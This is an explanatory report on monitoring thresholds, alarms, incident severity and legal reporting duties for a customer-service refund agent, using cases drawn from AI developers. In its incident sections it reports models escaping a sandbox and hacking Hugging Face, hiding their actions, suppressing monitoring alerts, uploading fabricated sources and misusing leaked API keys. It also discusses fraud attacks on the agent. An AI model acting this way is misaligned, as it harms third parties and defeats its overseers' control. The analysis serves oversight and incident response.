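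A more sensitive detector wouldn't have changed the decision about the first account, because the existing detector had already flagged it. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. A lower threshold may also lead the police to question people who were writing fiction or venting their anger. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many cases the reviewers considered and how often the police found a real danger.

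### Error budgets and burn rates

For failures common enough to count, software engineers already have a good method. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from its guidance on running reliable services, starts with a service level objective (SLO), such as handling 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the failures that the service can have and still meet its objective. The burn rate measures how fast the service is using up that budget:

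- burn rate = current failure rate / failure rate that the objective allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 10, it lasts three.

Simpler rules can alert engineers too often or too late. An alert that fires whenever the failure rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. If the rate had to stay too high for a full hour before the alert fired, a total outage would use 140% of the month's budget before engineers were alerted.

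Google recommends starting with three alerts. A page interrupts the engineer on call immediately, while a ticket can wait until the next working day.

| Share of the 30-day budget used | Period | Burn rate | Response | Unauthorised refunds by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page | 6 |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page | 15 |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Ticket | 30 |

The last column applies these settings to the retailer's limit of ten unauthorised refunds a day, or 300 in 30 days. Google also checks a shorter period, typically a twelfth as long, to confirm that the failures are still happening. Without that check, the one-hour alert could continue for most of an hour after engineers fixed the fault.

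These settings don't work for the agent's 90% success requirement, which allows 60,000 failures in 30 days. The first alert requires 2% of those, or 1,200 failures, in an hour. The agent handles only about 830 conversations an hour, so the alert wouldn't fire even if they all failed. Google warns of this problem with a 90% objective. The retailer could instead page an engineer when 20% of an hour's conversations fail, a burn rate of 2. With a normal failure rate of 8%, that would almost never happen by chance.

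Very rare events cause the opposite problem. In Google's example, a service gets ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% objective, so a single failure uses 13.9% of its monthly error budget and immediately pages someone. Google suggests combining similar services, making each failure less harmful, or adding artificial requests. Artificial requests can hide a fault that affects only real users, because their successes lower the measured failure rate. The retailer's two serious failures a day are too rare for a burn rate to be much use, so it makes more sense to investigate each one.

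### Small declines that last

A small decline may not trigger any of these alerts for weeks. Suppose staff grade 200 random conversations a day, and 16 of them normally fail. A control chart, which factories have long used to monitor production, sets a limit three standard deviations above the normal number. Here the alarm would go off at 28 failures, which would happen by chance about once a year. If the failure rate rose from 8% to 10%, failures would average only 20 a day, and the chart would take about three weeks to raise an alarm.

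The chart is slow because it considers each day separately. The cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the excess forward:

- today's total = yesterday's total + today's failures − 18, or zero if that is negative

Each day, the running total changes by the number of failures minus 18, which is halfway between 16 and 20. Normal days tend to lower the total, but it can't fall below zero, so a long good spell can't offset a later decline. With an alarm at 17, false alarms again come roughly once a year, but the retailer would detect the rise to 10% in about nine days on average. For example, failures of 20, 23, 19, 22 and 24 on successive days take the total from zero to 18, enough to trigger the alarm, although no single day comes close to 28.

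*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places language model monitoring in this tradition, which aims to detect a change quickly without too many false alarms. It also notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for deployed agents that learn or receive changing inputs. For example, the retailer's failure rate might rise every December because customers ask harder questions.

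*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) solves a similar problem in credit-risk models. Its monitor takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether the model's scores still indicate which loans will default. A recession that raises the odds of default equally for everyone therefore doesn't count as a fault in the model. The retailer could similarly compare the agent with human staff, much as it compared the agent with the old system during the staged release.

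### Checking the results every day

An ordinary significance test makes a poor daily alarm. Its 5% false-alarm limit applies to one test on a sample whose size the team fixed in advance, and false alarms accumulate over repeated tests, as they do across many checks at once. If the team tests new data each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Retesting a running total raises that chance more slowly, because each total overlaps with the last, but it still rises as the team keeps checking.

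Sequential tests allow for this. In one kind, the retailer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the failure rate has risen from 8% to 10%. Each failed conversation multiplies the money by 0.10/0.08, or 1.25, and each successful one multiplies it by 0.90/0.92, or about 0.98. If the failure rate is still 8%, the money neither grows nor shrinks on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the retailer checks. If the failure rate is 10% from the start, the money will reach $20 after about 1,200 conversations, or six days at 200 a day.

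This guarantee can delay the alarm. While nothing is wrong, most runs lose money, and the average holds up only because a few lucky runs win a lot. If the decline began after 100 normal days, this bet would need more than three months to recover and raise the alarm. The retailer could restart the bet regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the 5% limit would no longer cover the whole period. It could also bet less while the results show no sign of a decline.

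Researchers have recently begun applying sequential tests to language models. *E-valuator* (2025) uses them to make automated checks of agents' work more reliable. The most useful application for the retailer is probably in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), which deals with graders that change. If the grading model's supplier updates it without notice, the refund agent's scores may fall even though the agent is no worse.

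Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already graded. The automated grader regularly scores some of them again. Changes in the agent can't affect these old items, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. Li then compared different alarms on the anchor scores, using two public datasets:

| Alarm | False alarms when nothing had changed | Detection of a slightly more lenient grader |
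|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test after every new score | 75% and 67% | Not meaningful, with so many false alarms |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of the cumulative sum | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| Sequential test | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% |

This is strong evidence against repeating an ordinary test, but weaker evidence against cumulative sums in general, because Li tried only one version, on simulated streams of 1,200 items. The sequential test also needed many anchor items. It detected the lenient grader only 7% of the time with 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 live items, whereas the results above used 200 anchors and rescored one after every five live items.

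Li also found that a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor that tracked topics separately detected it. The retailer should therefore track damaged goods separately in live use, as it does in its regression tests.

A better test doesn't help if the signal it monitors doesn't track the failure. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), language models' accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a dialogue, but measures of coherence and stability didn't. The models' replies became more alike as they failed, and an alarm set to go off when coherence or stability dropped would have missed the failure.

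### From an alarm to an action

If failures jump within an hour of a release, the new version is the most likely cause, and software can restore the previous one without waiting for a person. An automatic rollback does little harm if the alarm is false, since the previous version was working an hour earlier. It helps little if something else caused the failures, such as a new kind of fraud, and it can't recover refunds the agent has already paid.

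People also have to connect the alarm with the right change. When faults affected Claude in August 2025, complaints spiked on the day Anthropic changed how it distributed requests, but the company didn't immediately link the two because the change seemed routine. Later, it couldn't reproduce one of the other faults on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the suspect code there anyway, which was sensible because waiting for proof would have risked more bad answers.

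Some faults do their damage before anyone can respond. Google calculates that a total outage uses up the monthly error budget for a 99.999% objective in 26 seconds. If only 1% of users have the faulty version, the budget lasts 43 minutes, which gives an engineer time to act.

When a person has to decide, the retailer also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers or the engineers can't agree. Under a default-to-stop rule, the activity stops unless someone shows it is safe to continue. In August 2026, OpenAI said that after an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

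A default-to-stop rule needs precise alerts. If the refund agent stopped for 30 minutes after each of the first detector's 202 daily alerts, the pauses would add up to 101 hours a day. With the 0.01% false-flag rate, the total would be about two hours. The retailer can also suspend only the agent's power to issue refunds, so that it can still answer questions. Because a false alarm then does less harm, the earlier cost rule justifies acting on weaker evidence.

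The retailer's alarms might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Automatic action | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refund above $100 | One | Suspend refunds | Engineer on call, immediately |
| All unauthorised refunds | 6 in an hour or 15 in six hours | Suspend refunds | Engineer on call, immediately |
| Failed conversations | 20% in an hour | Restore the previous version if it was replaced that day | Engineer on call, immediately |
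| Daily sample of 200 graded conversations | Cumulative sum of 17 | None | Product team, next working day |
| Anchor conversations | Sequential test raises an alarm | Mark the grader's recent scores as unreliable | Evaluation team, next working day |

The engineer who responds also assigns a severity level, which determines who else must be told. Every few months, the retailer should set off each alarm on purpose, including once in the middle of the night, and time how long someone takes to act.

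## Incident thresholds: severity levels and reporting duties

When an alarm goes off, the on-call engineer has to decide whether the event is an incident, how serious it is, and what the retailer must do about it. The retailer should settle most of this in advance, because it is hard to devise severity levels while responding to an alarm in the middle of the night. For the most serious events, the law may also require a report to a public authority within days.

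### Hazards, near misses and harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how a flaw turns into harm. A hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation arises when the flaw is exposed to the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event is one that did. Only near misses and harm events count as incidents. The paper presents these as working definitions because there was no agreed standard definition as of July 2025.

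Suppose the refund agent believes anyone who claims to be a store manager. This flaw is a hazard during testing and a situation once customers can use the agent. If a fraudster uses it to claim $5,000, the attempt is a near miss if the bank blocks the payment and a harm event if the money leaves the account.

Dangerous conduct in a test is normally just a hazard, because the test keeps it away from anyone it could hurt. But if someone has accidentally connected the test to a live payment system, the agent can give away real money. A sensible rule classifies what the model does inside the test environment as a finding, and unrequested action against anything outside it as at least a near miss.

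KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a case that falls on both sides of this line. A researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, as asked. It then built a route to the wider internet, which went beyond the request and should count as a near miss even if no harm followed.

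### Grading an incident

The retailer might use four severity levels, each with its own duties.

| Level | What has happened | Containment | Who must know | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm that is continuing or spreading, such as a fraud method that customers are sharing | Shut the agent down | Senior management and lawyers, within an hour | Starts at once, with a written report to the board |
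| 2 | Serious harm that has stopped, such as one $5,000 refund to a stranger | Suspend refunds | Head of customer service and lawyers, the same day | Engineers find the cause before refunds resume |
| 3 | Limited harm, such as 30 customers who got the wrong deadline for returns | Correct the fault and contact the customers | Product team, next working day | Short written account |
| 4 | A fault that harmed nobody and could not have done much harm | None | Nobody outside the team | Monthly review for patterns |

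Near misses are harder to grade because there is no damage to measure. One option is to grade the harm that would have followed if the last barrier had failed, then adjust the grade according to why the barrier held. If the bank's check for suspicious payments stopped the $5,000 refund, the retailer could reasonably lower the grade from level 2 to level 3. If the payment failed only because the fraudster's card had expired, the grade should stay at level 2, because luck prevented the loss and the next card will probably work.

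The first grade will often rest on little information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a bad refund is part of a spreading fraud, and underreacting would cost nine times as much as overreacting. The cost rule sets the threshold at 10%, which is below 20%, so the engineer should start at level 1 and lower the grade later if the refund turns out to be isolated. The retailer should keep both grades on record so it can see how often the first one was too high.

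OpenAI describes a similar sequence in its governance framework. Under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, the company receives reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff decide whether an event qualifies as an incident, set its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams contain it and investigate its cause, scope and impact, and the company then works on longer-term fixes. OpenAI considers separately whether a law or voluntary commitment requires an outside report. This separation makes sense because engineers need a broad definition they can apply quickly, while legal definitions are narrow and take time to interpret. The framework doesn't give the severity levels, so outsiders can't check whether the company grades incidents consistently.

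OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and how an event is classified can determine how the company responds. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that company officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* contrasts the wiki case, which had looked to the company like a research finding, with the later attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI handled under its usual security procedures.

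The two cases differed in harm, but in both the agents used somebody else's website without permission. It would be safer to send every such event to one team to decide what duties apply before anyone labels it as a research or security matter.

### Legal triggers and deadlines

Incident thresholds differ across four sets of rules. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful models.

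| Rule | Covered events | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | When the provider becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Not yet in practice: the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
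| EU code of practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | When the provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, for signatories, since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from interference with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception that defeats the developer's controls | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yes, since January 2026 |
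| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | When the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules is likely to cover a bad refund, because the retailer's agent isn't a high-risk system as the EU defines it and the retailer doesn't develop powerful models. If the agent gave out customers' addresses, ordinary data protection law would matter much more.

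The EU sets its shortest deadlines for harm that can spread, such as a power grid failure, where a warning on the second day may still help someone. The company is unlikely to understand the cause by then, so both EU rules let it send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how many days it allows. Suppose a system injures someone on day 1, the company receives a complaint on day 10, and its engineers confirm on day 20 that the system was responsible. A 15-day deadline expires on day 25 if the clock starts with the complaint, and on day 35 if it starts with the confirmation. Under the second rule, a company gains time by investigating slowly. New York's "good reason to believe" test reduces the incentive to do so. However, none of the four clocks starts when the harm occurs, so a company with poor monitoring could report a year-old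 incident on time.

These reports also go to officials, not to the public. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires an AI developer to disclose publicly that its model did the hacking.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, because the filters would have hidden the models' real ability. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

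The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then gained higher privileges and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might be storing the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a second previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to the evaluation.

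The models had permission to hack only inside the test. This became an incident for OpenAI when they left the sandbox, and a harm event when they entered another company's servers. It would be level 1 on the retailer's scale because the attack was still going on when Hugging Face found it.

The incident probably met the EU code's threshold for a serious cybersecurity breach, which carries a five-day deadline. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, and OpenAI announced its models' role on July 21, which was within five days even if the deadline ran from Hugging Face's post. But a public announcement is not a report to the AI Office. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them in the remarks KQED quotes. It is also debatable how the code applies to an internal test that included an unreleased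 model.

KQED concludes that SB 53 required no report, because nobody was hurt, the harm wasn't catastrophic, and the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The last reason is weaker than the others, because the exclusion is part of the statute's clause on deception and covers evaluations meant to provoke that deception. OpenAI meant to measure hacking, not to test whether its models would defeat its own controls. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) also reports that the agent tried to hide its actions. California could therefore argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but it would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The same question would arise under the RAISE Act, which has similar definitions, if it were in force.

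### The Medicare case

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. In the case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, the access reportedly occurred on June 18 and was discovered in August, and OpenAI reportedly notified the government on September 10.

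On those dates, the government waited 84 days. OpenAI took 10 to 40 of those days to send the notice after its discovery, depending on the day in August it was made. It would have missed a five-day deadline regardless, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if the discovery came on August 26 or later.

Quite possibly, no such deadline applied. The case involved unauthorised access to data rather than death, injury or catastrophe, so it would normally fall below California's threshold. The EU code could treat it as a cybersecurity breach if it was serious enough, but it is doubtful that the code covers an event in Australia. Article 73 wouldn't apply because it covers only high-risk systems.

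Better detection would have helped more than a stricter deadline, because at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

### OpenAI's voluntary targets

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of misbehaviour. The framework covers conduct that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Its threshold is much lower than the legal thresholds. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, a case can qualify without causing harm or forming part of a wider pattern.

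Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to a track. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, go to a slower track. This track has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

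OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone to the slow track. The Medicare case probably would have too, since it involved a foreign government. The company has set firm dates for its milder cases and none for its worst ones, the reverse of the EU's approach. One reason is that victims may need time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it. Another is that a complex investigation can't finish on schedule. But a short first notice doesn't have to wait for the full investigation. OpenAI says it may issue one, and a fixed deadline for that notice would make the framework considerably stronger.

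The first six reports show how long OpenAI used to take to publish such cases. In October 2025, a model worked out which lakes were larger than a given size, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite a source. OpenAI discovered this on May 25, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published it 114 days later. It found another case on August 9 and published it after 38 days. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. Six business days would be a large improvement if counted from when an employee flags the case. If the count starts only when a team decides that the case is ready, the team can meet the target by delaying that decision.

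The reports also vary in seriousness. Some models hid their mistakes during training, which is a hazard under Wei and Heim's definitions. Another model searched public code for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for online services, and used one without permission. That action reached outside the test environment, so it was at least a near miss. Publishing both kinds under one heading is fine for researchers, but readers who want to know how dangerous each event was need a severity grade on each report.

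### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing is a public nuisance.

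Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been no worse than the uploaded file of lakes, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a severity grade for each, the count is a poor measure of the danger, and a company that looked less carefully would count fewer incidents.

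OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and the new framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

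The two claims rest on consumer protection and nuisance law, so a developer can still be sued over conduct that falls below a reporting threshold. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count violations quite differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably hurt the company more than the fines.

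Bonta says in the complaint that in early October OpenAI reported finding internally deployed agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This finding may come closer to SB 53's deception clause than the Hugging Face breach did. If agents did this deceptively during ordinary internal work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't help the company. The dispute would then be whether the conduct materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be hard for either side to prove.

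### How low the threshold should be

The case for a low threshold is that near misses reveal faults before those faults hurt anyone. OpenAI disclosed another escape one day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. An unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. That sandbox also had a single link to a service that fetches software packages. If another developer had read about a similar escape a few months earlier, it might have checked its own package service.

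Older industries provide some evidence that more incidents are found when more groups report them. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. In an emergency-room study, healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also helped identify them. Neither study shows that the extra reports prevented accidents.

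The main objection to a low reporting threshold is that recipients will get more reports than they can handle. How serious this is depends on who has to report. Suppose 20 leading developers each report 80 incidents a year, and each report takes an official ten hours. The 1,600 reports would need about ten full-time staff, which a government can afford. If 10,000 companies that merely use AI each reported ten near misses a year, handling the reports would need more than 600 staff. A low threshold therefore seems reasonable for developers of the most powerful models, but not for every company that uses AI.

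A low threshold can also discourage honest reporting. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more freely when they don't expect a fine. A state attorney general has now quoted OpenAI's own count against it, and some other developers may respond by counting less carefully.

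But leaving disclosure to the companies hasn't worked well either. AI firms have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Public databases aren't enough to solve this, because they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, as Wei and Heim point out. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries they examined also have other reporting systems.

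Those industries usually separate the channels. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and Wei and Heim suggest that AI may likewise need one system for learning and another for accountability. Developers could send brief, confidential reports of near misses to a body that can't fine them, and report serious harm to a regulator under a short deadline. A confidential report shouldn't excuse a company from reporting serious harm to the regulator, because companies would then report their worst incidents only through the confidential channel.

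The retailer can do the same on a small scale. An engineer who connected a test to the live payment system should be able to admit it without fear of punishment. Unauthorised refunds can be found without a confession because they already appear in the payment records.

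## How the four thresholds constrain one another

Each of the retailer's thresholds can look sensible and still conflict with the others. Suppose the refund agent must succeed in 90% of conversations at launch, each update may score up to two percentage points below the previous version, and an alarm goes off if the weekly success rate falls below 85%. An agent that launches at exactly 90% can fall to 88%, 86% and then 84% in three permitted updates. The alarm then goes off even though every version passed its test. At that rate, 3,200 conversations fail each day, and the staff can rescue only 2,000.

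A version that is truly two points worse passes a non-inferiority test only 5% of the time, but smaller losses can get through. With 5,000 test cases, a version that is one point worse passes about 85% of the time, and six such losses take the agent from 90% to 84%. A larger test would only make the engineers more certain that each loss was within the margin, so it wouldn't prevent this decline.

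### Small losses that add up

Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drug trials, explains how it happens. One trial finds drug B no worse than drug A, a later trial finds drug C no worse than drug B, and nobody checks how much of drug A's original benefit remains. The paper recommends basing the margin partly on the trials that first compared drug A with a placebo.

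Losses might cancel out if enough updates improved the agent. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sizes of 174 drug trials to simulate how often a treatment that passes is worse than the old one. The figure for the median trial was 56% when they assumed that 69% of all the new treatments tested were worse, and the average was 36% when they assumed that half were. The retailer's risk similarly depends on why its engineers make changes, because updates meant to save money are more likely to lose a little quality than updates meant to fix faults.

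Replacing the underlying language model could use up the whole allowance at once. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on trustworthiness tests. Scores changed by eight points on average, and nearly half of the changes were declines. By the paper's rough estimate, chance alone would have produced an average change of about two points.

Losses can also be hard to add up because they affect different people. In spring 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse, each affecting a different part of its traffic on a different schedule. According to Anthropic, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration, which made the individual causes harder to find.

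### A fixed baseline or a loss budget

One way to stop small regressions from adding up is to compare every update with the launch version. With a two-point margin, an agent that launched at 90% can't fall below 88%, however many updates follow. But if engineers later raise its score to 94%, a single update could lower it to 88% and still pass.

Another repair is a budget for total loss. The retailer might allow a total of three points, and the engineers could use two on a cheaper model and one on shorter instructions. Gains don't refill the budget, so an agent that reaches 94% with the budget unused can't later fall below 91%. But the budget eventually runs out, and then it rules out even a tiny loss that would save a lot of money. Renewing it every year would permit a loss of three points a year. It is safer to renew it only when a version proves better than all earlier ones.

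The engineers also shouldn't calculate the total loss by adding up separate test results. If they test each update on 1,000 fresh cases, each measured loss has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the total after nine updates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even if all nine tests measured a loss of exactly zero, the true total could still be four points. Testing the newest version directly against the launch version avoids this buildup of error, but the retailer has to keep the launch version working, which may be impossible if a supplier withdraws the old model.

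In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. They measured how many sick patients the software identified and how many healthy ones it cleared. An update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switched places with each update. Every update could therefore pass as a reasonable trade-off while the software got worse on both. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the final accuracy, which was almost the same on both measures.

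| What each update had to match | Slow decline, starting at 79% | Improvement, then ups and downs, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| The previous approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The first version | 78% | 75% |
| Every approved version, with a limit on expected bad approvals | 78% | 80% |

The strictest rule did well in both simulations, but it was slower to approve good updates. When the proposed versions improved quickly, it averaged about 75% over the whole period, while the rule that compared each proposed version with the previous one averaged 77%. It also stopped offering protection when the patients changed so much that the better version became the worse one. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

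Comparisons with earlier versions also can't guarantee that any version is good enough, so the retailer still needs its 90% requirement after launch. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) acknowledges that methods that limit errors relative to the best available sequence of updates have this problem, because even the best sequence could be very poor.

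### The order of the bars

Consistent thresholds start from the lowest success rate the retailer can tolerate for long. That rate is 90%, because its staff can rescue 2,000 failed conversations a day. The gates should keep every version at or above this level, and the alarm should be set far enough below it that random variation rarely sets it off.

| Decision | Original threshold | Revised threshold |
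|---|---|---|
| First release | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Update | At most two points below the previous version | At most two points below the best earlier version, and at least 90% |
| Weekly alarm | Below 85% | Below 88% |

An agent that launches at 92% now has two points to lose, and one that launches at 90% has none. (The retailer may still replace a live version that has fallen below 90% with a better one that hasn't quite reached it.)

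The gap between 90% and 88% depends on how many live conversations the staff grade. They grade 200 a day, or 1,400 a week. An agent whose true success rate is 90% would fall below 88% by chance in about one week in 160, or once every three years. If the retailer applied the same limit to each day's 200 conversations, it would get a false alarm about once a week. An alarm set above 90% would make even less sense, because it would go off for versions the gates had correctly approved.

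Launch results give a first estimate of the agent's normal range in live use, but the retailer should correct it after a few weeks. If an agent that scored 92% in testing succeeds only 88% of the time with customers, lowering the alarm threshold would hide the problem. The retailer should find out which requests the test left out, add them to it, and check whether the agent should have launched.

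### An incident limit that the launch test can't support

The launch test may also be far too small to support the incident limit. Suppose the retailer will tolerate one serious failure, such as giving out a customer's address, in every 10,000 conversations, which works out to two a day. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 test cases without a failure to support that limit. A test of 1,000 cases without a failure supports only a limit 30 times as high. An agent that fails at ten times the tolerated rate has a 37% chance of passing this smaller test, and would then cause about 20 serious failures a day.

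An agent's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for the agent to have a good chance of passing the larger test. At half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

The retailer could collect the evidence during a staged release, which would take 15 days at 2,000 conversations a day. It could also keep the agent from seeing addresses it doesn't need. If it launches after 1,000 cases, it relies on live monitoring to catch what the test couldn't. The monitoring has to work from the first day, and the retailer has to pay people to check its alerts, most of which will be false.

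### From attack results to live harm

To compare a red-team result with an incident limit, the retailer has to allow for the share of live conversations that are hostile:

- successful attacks a day = conversations a day × hostile share × attack success rate

If 1% of the agent's 20,000 daily conversations are hostile, and 2% of those succeed, about four attacks a day do harm. That is within the retailer's limit of ten a day if each attack causes an unauthorised refund, but twice its limit of two a day if each exposes a customer's address.

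The retailer can't measure the hostile share well, because a successful fraudster may look like an honest customer. Suppose staff read 1,000 random conversations and recognise ten as hostile. The true share of recognisable attacks could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which would mean two to seven successful attacks a day, plus any from attacks the staff didn't recognise. The 2% success rate is uncertain too, since professional testers may be more skilled than most fraudsters but may also have missed a trick that a fraudster will find.

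Both the number of attempts to exploit a weakness and the share that succeed can jump once people learn about it, for example when a customer posts a method that works half the time.

| Situation | Hostile share | Attack success rate | Successful attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people try | 0.1% | 2% | 0.4 |
| The retailer's estimate | 1% | 2% | 4 |
| A method spreads | 5% | 50% | 500 |

The retailer can reverse the calculation to set its red-team threshold. If 1% of conversations were hostile, it could accept an attack success rate of 5% and stay within ten unauthorised refunds a day. If 5% were hostile, the highest success rate it could accept would be 1%. The 5% hostile share is the better planning assumption, because the retailer can't quickly retrain the agent when an attack method spreads.

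Even that threshold wouldn't help against a new method that works half the time, so the retailer also needs its incident alarm. At 500 successful attacks a day, the alarm for six unauthorised refunds in an hour would go off after about 17 minutes and suspend refunds. Without the alarm, the method could cost the retailer hundreds of refunds before staff arrived the next morning.

### Turning failures into tests

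Suppose a red-teamer discovers that the agent believes anyone who claims to be a store manager. The finding blocks the launch until the engineers fix the weakness. The red-teamer's conversation with the agent then becomes a regression test that every later version must pass. If a fraudster discovers the weakness first, the team contains the incident, turns the fraudster's conversation into a regression test, and asks red-teamers to try variations before refunds resume.

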